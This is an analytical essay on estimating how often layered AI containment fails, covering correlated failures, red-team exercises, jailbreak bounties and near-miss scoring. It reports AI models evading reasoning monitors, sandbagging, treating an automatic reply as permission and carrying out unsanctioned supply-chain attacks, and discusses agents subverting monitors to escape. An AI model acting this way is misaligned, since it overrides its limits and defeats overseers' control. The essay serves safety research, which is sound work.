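| 10 per cent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 per cent | 1 in 2 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 per cent | Every time | 1 in 100 |

The model assumes that the same demands are hard for every layer. If the layers work in different ways, the variance of difficulty across demands is replaced by the covariance between difficulty for one layer and difficulty for the other, as Littlewood and Rushby explain. This covariance is negative if the demands that defeat one layer tend to be easy for the other, and the two layers then fail together less often than the product of their pfds would suggest. So a monitor with a mediocre pfd may be more useful than one with a lower pfd if it catches what the training misses.

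These figures all assume that demands arrive at random, but an attacker or an agent trying to escape will look for the hard ones. In the table's second row, somebody who can recognise a hard demand faces three layers that each fail one time in ten, and gets past all three on 1 attempt in 1,000. Over about 700 attempts, the chance of getting through at least once is better than even. Researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI reported in 2025 that attacking the AI safeguards in a chain one at a time can succeed far more often than attacking them all at once.

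### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software extremely reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested version.

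Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Cases where three or more versions failed together matter more for three-layer containment. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect fewer than one such case in the million, but there were 704. The published counts imply that three versions picked at random all failed together about once in 900,000 cases. Redundancy therefore made failure about 600 times rarer than with a typical single version, but still some 7,000 times as common as multiplying the individual failure rates predicts.

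About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as the others.

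Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students called the experiment's programming process casual, its problem small and its testing inadequate. In their own study, six teams had each written the same program in a different language, and only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that testers removed before accepting the programs.

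Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were published. They also pointed out that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence. All these experiments used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their problem, and said it might or might not fail for others.

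Industrial experience is more encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight control systems have used diverse software for a very long time, apparently without a critical failure in the parts that use it. They think there is ample evidence that diversity helps on average, but very little evidence of how much it helps any particular system.

Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may be more alike than versions written by different people, and so more likely to fail together.

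The agent's operators could run a similar experiment on their first two layers. They would give the agent a large set of tasks and record where its training failed. The monitor has nothing to catch when the agent behaves well, so they would also set up a second agent to carry out the harmful action on every task, and record where the monitor missed it. If a tenth of the tasks were hard, as in the earlier example, 10,000 tasks would produce about ten joint failures instead of the one expected if the layers failed independently. That many tasks would be enough to detect strong dependence, but ruling out weak dependence would take millions, and even weak dependence can invalidate a claim of one in a million. However, three layers cannot fail together more often than two of them do, so a measured joint failure rate for the training and the monitor gives an upper limit for all three without any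 assumption about the isolation.

### When another layer adds danger

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can create risks. According to Downer, Sagan's 1993 history of accidents with American nuclear weapons found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly triggered nuclear wars. In a 2004 paper, Sagan asked whether adding guards always makes a nuclear site safer. Each extra guard might be working for the thieves. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 for each guard, a force of 100 has nearly a 10 per cent chance of including at least one traitor. Guards who know others are on duty may also pay less attention, and managers who believe a site is well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

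Downer uses an invented aircraft to show that extra backups can do harm even if they fail independently. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Having four engines instead of two makes it very unlikely that all of them stop, but doubles the number that could explode. The chance of losing the aircraft rises from 2.8 per cent with two engines to 3.9 per cent with four. Downer adds that Boeing made a similar argument, with very different probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

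The agent's monitor could add danger in the ways Sagan describes. It reads everything the agent does and can halt it, so an agent that subverts the monitor gains its information and authority. The people who train the agent may be less careful because they expect the monitor to catch their mistakes. After a long record of successful monitoring, the operators may also give the agent wider permissions, which would place more frequent and more difficult demands on the isolation. Monitoring can still be a good idea, but multiplying the agent's risk by the monitor's pfd omits all these effects.

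### Shared weaknesses in AI safeguards

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether different AI alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. It covers seven techniques and seven conditions, called failure modes.

Three of the conditions concern how people develop and train AI. Developers may refuse to spend money or sacrifice performance for safety, AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly, and judging work may be no easier than producing it. The other four concern how AI systems behave. The systems may learn to feign good behaviour early in training, collude with one another, or behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. The last condition is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

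| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI system does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
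| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Dung and Mai judge that the techniques fail in 27 of the 49 combinations. The first three techniques fit most easily into current training methods, but they share five failure modes, so combining them gives less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to dangerous behaviour in new situations. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair because this is the only failure mode Dung and Mai clearly assign to both. They recommend research on combining the two, although it is still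 unclear whether debate works in practice.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Their text is sometimes more critical than their table. For example, they warn in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a failure mode for it. They count a technique as having a failure mode if its chance of failing under that condition is more than negligible. That could mean 2 per cent or 90 per cent, so nobody can calculate a joint failure probability from the table. The table also covers mainly the first of the agent's three layers, because Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations. A developer can use it to help choose several kinds of training, but not to determine whether the monitor will fail when the training does.

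Other researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, which matters when one model monitors another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the overlap expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, reports that on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Both studies relied mostly on ordinary test questions rather than attempts to evade a monitor, so neither provides a value of β for the agent and its monitor. Their results suggest that buying the monitor from a different company is not enough to make its errors independent of the agent's.

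### A layer simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe one case in which multiplication is justified even though some demands are harder than others. Layer A is complex, and everyone expects it to fail occasionally. Layer B is "possibly perfect", meaning it is so simple that it may have no fault that could make it fail when needed. The idea came from Sizewell B's shutdown software, about 100,000 lines long, and its much simpler hardware backup.

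Let p be A's pfd and q the probability that B is imperfect. A joint failure requires A to fail on the demand and B to be imperfect. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so A's failure on a hard demand is no evidence about B. It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The product is an upper limit because Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the two layers fail together on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Engineers can estimate p by testing A and judge q from proofs, inspection and the simplicity of B's design.

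An assessor may still be wrong about both layers for the same reason. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the danger, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability, C, that some shared mistake makes both layers certain to fail, so the limit becomes roughly C + p × q. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the lowest probability that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause failures. That raises the limit in the example to 2 in 100,000. Better layers could reduce p × q but not C, which is already ten times the agent operators' target of one in a million, so anyone who accepts this convention has to reject a claim to have met that target, however many layers there are. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to the problem of shared mistakes in *Modelling the probability of failure on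 demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Possible perfection also helps when a failure would be final, because a layer with an ordinary pfd will eventually fail if demands keep coming. If q is 1 in 100 and there is no shared mistake, the chance of a joint failure is at most 1 per cent over any number of demands. But a 1 per cent chance of extinction is still far too high, so the evidence for B's perfection would have to be much stronger than in this example.

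Few containment layers could qualify. Of the agent's three layers, only the isolation, meaning the absence of any cable or radio, is simple enough, because a monitor built from a language model is as hard to check as the agent's training. Other candidates include a one-way optical link with no transmitter on the agent's side and a switch that cuts the power. A very small program that lets through only a few fixed messages might also qualify if engineers could prove it correct.

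Even these layers can be perfect only at a narrow task. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as never allowing the critical failure, which here is irreversible harm outside the isolated network. An agent on that network can still cause such harm if people read its answers and act on them. The operators could claim that the isolation may be perfect only if they restricted the agent's output so severely that the agent lost much of its usefulness.

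A simple layer also has to work without approval from the complex layer. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could no longer send commands. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to raise the alarm. Similarly, a power switch that works only after the monitor has confirmed an alert is no more reliable than the monitor.

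If an agent escapes even once in testing, that also disproves the claim that the isolation layer is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby hold that engineers should then replace the whole layer, because repairing the one fault gives no reason to believe it was the only one.

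## Red teams and planted faults

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that tries to defeat a safeguard so that its owners learn its weaknesses before an enemy does. It searches, as an attacker would, for the demands that a layer handles worst. Most red teams are used to find weaknesses to repair. Using one to measure how well a layer works is harder, because the result depends on the red team as much as on the layer.

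### Terms to settle before the attack

When the operators of the AI agent hire a team to attack the monitor, they can interpret the result only if both sides agree beforehand on what the attackers may do and what counts as a win.

| What to settle | Example for the monitor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Six people who have defeated commercial monitors before | Experts may succeed where beginners fail |
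| Access | They know the monitor's design and can see its alerts | A capable agent might work out as much |
| Time | 400 hours in total | A longer search might have succeeded |
| Incentive | $20,000 for each new way through | Badly paid attackers give up early |
| Success criterion | The agent finishes a listed forbidden task before any alert | With a vague criterion, either side can claim to have won |
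| Stopping rule | The team stops when the hours run out | Operators could otherwise stop at a flattering moment |
| Reporting | An outside body publishes the result, good or bad | Operators could otherwise bury a failure |

The rule for ending a red-team exercise is easy to get wrong. Suppose the operators repair each weakness as the team finds it and stop after the first week without a new one. If the team finds one weakness a week on average and the repairs don't help, 37 per cent of weeks will still pass without a find by chance. The exercise will usually end within three weeks, and because it ends only after a week without a find, that last week will look reassuring however bad the monitor is.

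If the team spends its 400 hours and finds no way through, the operators have learned that this effort by these people found nothing. They can't treat hours of searching like demands, because the hours are not independent trials. Six people who share a wrong idea about where the monitor is weak can waste all 400 hours on it, and once somebody has the right idea, others can copy the attack in minutes. Even if successful attacks came at random and at a constant rate, the zero-failure rule would only put that rate below one per 133 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. At a rate close to that limit, 133 equally good attackers working in parallel could expect about one success in their first hour.

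### Mock attacks on power plants and airports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has led mock commando attacks on nuclear plants since 1991. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Oil & Gas 360 recounts, Congress required a mock attack at every plant every three years. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure. Inspectors walk round the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they have seen, with help from serving members of US special operations forces. A mock force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fights the mock force with simulated weapons while another continues to guard the plant.

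In 2025 the NRC ran 33 of these exercises at 17 plants and one fuel factory. It judged the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two, a failure rate of 6 per cent. From 2018 to 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year, and gave all the resulting findings its lowest grade of significance. The NRC also has a category for spoiled exercises, such as those the guards won by methods outside the plant's strategy. This is sensible because a lucky win would otherwise count as evidence for the strategy.

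With only 33 exercises, the true failure rate could be as high as 18 per cent. The terms of the exercises are a bigger limitation than their number. The guards know an attack is coming, and the attackers have only the equipment and tactics of the "design-basis threat", the kind of attack that regulations require a plant to withstand. A success is therefore evidence that alert guards can stop that kind of attack.

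The NRC voted in 2026 to phase the programme out. Its inspectors now run two exercises, but after 2028 they will watch a single one that the plant conducts. The NRC expects plants to get better at finding their own deficiencies. Edwin Lyman, a physicist quoted in Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, compared the new arrangement to professional wrestling and objected to the conflict of interest. A plant may well find more faults when it can look for them without fear of a penalty, but Lyman's objection is a good one as far as measurement is concerned, because outsiders will have less reason to believe a clean result when the same managers choose the scenario and run the attack.

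Airport screeners have done far worse. In 2015 Department of Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers got mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, according to Common Dreams (2015), citing ABC News. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Even allowing for chance, checkpoints were probably stopping fewer than 11 per cent of such attempts.

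The acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, lost his job. The department's secretary ordered new procedures, and the TSA opened a training academy, as Good Morning America reported. After another round of tests that year, the department's inspector general told reporters that his team had found "layers of security simply missing" (The Washington Times, 2015). An unnamed source told ABC News that by 2017 the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80 per cent, an account repeated by Fortune (2017). If that is right, and the tests were equally hard, screeners had improved from stopping about one attempt in 25 to about one in five.

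The TSA already knew about these problems, because its own covert tests had produced similar failures, as the inspector general told Congress according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. The big reforms nevertheless came after the figures reached the press. Outsiders now have difficulty following the results. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a 2019 review by Congress's auditors, reports that the TSA has improved its covert testing but omits the results because they are classified or sensitive.

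The nuclear guards were expecting an attack, while the airport screeners had to spot one among thousands of ordinary passengers, so the difference in their results doesn't mean the guards are sixteen times as good. The airport tests are closer to what a containment layer faces, since an agent's monitor will get no warning of an attack. They also show that a record without disasters can be weak evidence that a safeguard works. Checkpoints that missed nearly everything in tests had gone years without letting through a bomb that destroyed an airliner, because hardly any passengers are attackers.

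### Hours and dollars to defeat an AI safeguard

Most red-teaming of AI models looks for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request.

In 2024 Anthropic built a pair of filters, called constitutional classifiers, to block help with dangerous weapons. One filter reads the user's messages and the other reads the model's answers. The company invited outsiders to attack a prototype for about two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an answer counts only if it covers a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, so a vague or empty reply fails. None of the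 183 participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours in total, found a universal jailbreak.

The prototype also refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic revised it and tested the new version on 10,000 machine-written attacks. Of these, 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent when the filters were off. In February 2025 it opened a version to the public for a week, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours in total. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

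If each hour is again treated as a demand, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would suggest a rate below one per 1,000 hours. The public trial produced one in 3,700 hours, so the two results are compatible, though Anthropic had changed the filters in between. Both involved little effort compared with the attacks a popular product could face. If a product has a million users and one in a thousand of them spends four hours on an attack, that makes 4,000 hours, more than the whole public trial. The same week of the trial also counts as either four failures or one, depending on the success criterion.

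*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes successors to these filters that use less compute. Paid attackers spent about 1,700 hours on them without getting full answers to all eight target questions. Three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also attacked various versions.

AISI, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. A jailbreak counts only if it extracts forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every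 system it had tested up to then.

Seven hours is a great improvement on ten minutes, but it is still only a day's work. The improvement also applies only to biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily. The same model was much easier to defeat on other subjects, and simple, widely known attacks defeated some recent systems. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. A more capable model may be easier to attack if its monitor cannot follow the conversation, so the agent's first two layers may not improve together.

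FAR.AI measures attack effort in money. In July 2026, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. It defeated xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. The price makes the null result easier to use because operators can compare it with what a likely attacker could afford. Many criminal groups and any government could afford $14,000.

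Developers increasingly use AI systems as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it. The share of queries on which the model resisted rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 of them for an even chance of success at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. For jailbreaks that unfold over a long conversation, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series, which is the right measure against an attacker who can keep trying.

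### Tests with a layer switched off

The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's report cover the model alone, without the filters that protect it in public use. Testers often switch off the later layers because they would otherwise hide how often the first one fails.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of a cybersecurity exercise, as other agents had done in earlier incidents. In the tests described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The testers turned off OpenAI's classifiers, which normally block such attacks, to measure what the model would attempt without them.

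Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often requested permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, it still occasionally completed an attack. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the scenario, and a different reply or clearer instructions might have changed it.

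The 29.2 per cent is an estimate of how often the first layer fails in a situation designed to tempt it. It doesn't measure how often harm occurs or how often the layer fails in ordinary work, but the operators can use it to work out how reliable the later layers must be. If they wanted at most one joint failure in a million such situations, the remaining layers together would have to miss fewer than one in 290,000 of the first layer's failures. Switching from Sol to Astra would also leave the unchanged classifiers with more than four times as many attacks to stop.

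The test does not show whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks. The operators could find out by running the recorded attacks through the classifiers and counting the misses. That would measure how often the second layer fails when the first has already failed.

Researchers can also measure this by making the first layer fail on purpose. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a model's training had failed completely. Their red team instructed GPT-4 to hide flaws in the programs it wrote, and a weaker, more trusted model had to catch them with a little human help. OpenAI similarly asked Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra stayed undetected when it deliberately did badly on tests, and sometimes when it carried out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety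 rules when nobody asked it to. So on the company's own evidence, the first layer had become stronger but the second had become weaker, which a comparison of the first layers alone would not have shown.

Switching off a layer is safe only if something else takes its place. When AISI gave agents internet access in one evaluation, it found unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

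### Measuring the search with planted faults

When nobody finds a weakness in a layer, the layer may be sound or the searchers may be bad at finding weaknesses. Testers can tell which by planting faults (defects or attacks they already know about) and counting how many the searchers find.

Suppose the operators slip 50 disguised attacks into the agent's ordinary work, and the monitor detects 40. Its estimated detection rate for attacks like these is 80 per cent, which gives a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 5. With only 50 attacks, the true detection rate could easily be between 67 and 89 per cent. Airports routinely test their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag and records whether the screener notices.

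Harlan Mills of IBM proposed around 1970 that programmers could plant faults in their code to estimate how many real ones they had missed. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults and also find 24 real ones, they have presumably found about 80 per cent of the real ones too. The total would then be 24 / 0.8 = 30, with six left to find. This works only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful because people can plant only the kinds of fault they can imagine, and the faults that matter most for containment may be ones nobody has imagined.

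In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a model by training it to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use for training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong, without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

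All four teams were looking for the same planted fault, so three successes out of four do not establish a detection rate of 75 per cent. The exercise is better evidence about access, since it suggests that an auditor who can only talk to an agent may miss an objective that one with fuller access would find. The result probably also overstates how well auditors would do outside an exercise, because these teams knew they were being tested and had reason to expect a fault.

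A later exercise included honest models for comparison. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on tests than they could. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones. The most useful method was to train a model briefly on a correct example of the task, which brought out the ability it was hiding. This sometimes improved the honest models too, which an auditor might mistake for sandbagging. Nobody would have noticed these false alarms without honest models in the set. Monitors also need to be tested on harmless cases, because a useless monitor that flagged everything would still detect all 50 planted attacks.

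### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. Testers can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to faults without planting any, by having two teams search separately.

Suppose the first team finds 20 faults in the monitor, the second finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of the faults that exist. Since it found 15 altogether, the total should be about 30. In general, if the teams find a and b faults, with m in common, the estimate is

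N = a × b / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves five that neither team has seen.

The formula assumes that each fault is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Suppose there are 60 faults, 20 easy and 40 hard, and each team finds 16 easy ones and four hard ones. The two lists of 20 will share about 13 faults, nearly all of them easy, and the estimate will be 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Together the teams will have found about 27 faults, so the testers will believe they have missed about four when they have missed about 33. The same effect makes layers fail together on hard demands. The estimate also leaves out any faults that neither team has the skill to find.

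The estimate will instead be far too high if one team studies the software and the other studies the staff, because their lists will hardly overlap. With AI safeguards, it can also be hard to decide what to count. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and the size of the overlap depends on whether the testers notice this.

The number of remaining faults also can't be converted into a pfd. One of the five unseen faults might never matter in practice, or it might be the first one the agent finds. The estimate is most useful as a reason to keep looking. If the operators were about to stop but the overlap suggests that several faults remain, they should continue, preferably by hiring a third team with different habits.

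### Attackers who are stronger or know about the test

A red team can test a layer only against attackers who already exist, so its results can quickly go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If AISI had stopped after testing Sol, the network would have had a perfect record even though the next model could reliably defeat it.

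Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The testers had disabled the models' own safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no staff to respond to an intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence about a well-staffed company, and it is barely relevant to a network with no outside connection. But the mistake also counts against the defenders, because the network still contained this latent failure after experts had built it and reviewed its design.

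One reply is to limit the claim to the model tested. "The network held against GPT-5.6 Sol" is still true after Astra. The limited claim is useful to operators only if they refuse to run a more capable agent until someone has repeated the test. Repeating it may be cheap. The median successful run against Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, far less than a human team would charge. Operators could afford to have each new model attack their isolation before giving it real work.

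Using the newest model as the attacker closes most of the gap in capability, but operators may not be able to trust it. A model with the goal of escaping later would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in the test. AISI had not caught any model sandbagging without instructions to do so, though its report covers models only up to October 2025. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when asked to. Operators can reduce the danger by training the attacker to try hard and by using several unrelated models, since one honest and capable attacker is enough to reveal a weakness. They also need attackers that were not used to train the layer, because the layer may have learned to resist only the attacks it was trained on. OpenAI kept one attacker out of training for this reason and used it to generate half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

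Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which AISI named as the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation. The 29.2 per cent figure is too low if models behaved well to pass a suspected test, and too high if they attacked more freely because they concluded that nothing real was at stake.

This matters most for the agent's trained conduct, because the test is meant to show what the agent chooses to do. It matters much less for the isolation, which works the same way whether or not the attacker is a tester, and an attacker that gets through during a test has found a real hole. Operators can therefore learn more about the later layers by ordering a model to attack them than by waiting to see whether it will, although the model may not really be trying.

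To check trained conduct, operators can build tests from real work, which makes them harder for the model to recognise. They can also shuffle records of tests and real tasks and ask the model which are which. If the model can tell them apart, the tests need improving. If it does no better than chance, that gives some reassurance, but a model that deliberately hid the ability would score the same.

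## Learning from near misses and smaller failures

Layers also fail without being attacked. If some layers fail and the remaining ones prevent the disaster, engineers call the event a near miss, or a precursor. Because the layers faced a real demand, the evidence doesn't depend on a red team's skill. But a near miss mostly gives information about the layers that failed, even though how close it came to disaster depends on the ones that held.

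### How a regulator scores a near miss

The NRC has scored near misses at American nuclear plants since 1979, when it acted on a recommendation from Harold Lewis's review of the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts rank each event by how likely it was to end in core damage.

An analyst starts with a risk model of the plant, built from event trees and fault trees, and marks everything that failed in the real event as failed. Everything else keeps its usual probability of failure, even a pump that started during the event, because it might not have started. The model then gives the probability that the rest of the plant's defences would have failed too.

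Some precursors are faults that did no harm at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list for 2024 includes an oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, with a listed duration of 195 days. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In this case, the increase depends on the chance that the plant would have needed the generator during those 195 days and its other power supplies would also have failed.

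A fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if the increase was at least 1 in 1,000. In October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from its control room switch. The NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) estimates that this raised the probability of core damage by 3 in a million. An older annual NRC report counts 138 precursors in a decade and dates the last significant one to 2002.

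At Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where a stuck valve had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident, inspectors found that acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. The water was held in only by a thin stainless-steel liner that wasn't designed to hold the pressure by itself. To rate the severity of this near miss, analysts had to judge how likely the liner was to burst, and they couldn't get that probability from any plant's operating record.

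Analysts can also add the scores together to estimate how often cores will melt. The first study to do this, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for core melts. Much of the total came from Three Mile Island, which scored 1 because its core melted. The industry's own reviewers estimated a much lower rate because they gave more credit to the layers that had held.

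### Ten days of near misses

The operators of the AI agent could keep a similar score. In ten days the agent meets 10,000 occasions for harm. If each layer fails one time in 100, independently of the others, their log will on average contain these events:

| Event | Number in ten days | Chance that the remaining layers would also have failed | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training failed and the monitor halted the agent | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
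| The training and the monitor failed and the isolation held | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to about 0.02, but the expected number of joint failures in 10,000 demands is only 0.01. The sum counts the same risk twice, because the first row already includes the chance that the monitor will miss something and the second counts the time it did. The operators should use only one row. The second is better because it relies on an estimate for just one layer.

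A layer that is out of service adds to the score even if nothing happens. If the operators turn the monitor off for a day, 1,000 demands face only two layers, and the expected number of joint failures rises by

1,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.1

One uneventful day without the monitor therefore scores as high as ten events in which the monitor missed a misbehaving agent.

Suppose the log contains ten events of the second kind instead of one. The score rises to 0.1, and the operators learn that their first two layers fail together ten times as often as independence predicts. Separate tests of the layers would have missed this. But the score is still calculated on the assumption that the isolation fails one time in 100. If some demands are hard for every layer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the isolation may fail on one in ten of these demands, which would make the correct score 1. The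 operators cannot tell from the log which rate is right, because an isolation that fails one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of holding ten times in a row. Any error in the assumed rate affects every event in the sum the same way, so collecting more events does not average it out.

### Reading a near miss as a success

People often misinterpret a near miss long before anyone calculates a score. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations fail to learn from near misses because managers treat them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decision had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

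In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a simulated space mission. Everyone received the same failure data, but participants who also read about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and they attribute the riskier choices to a drop in felt risk.

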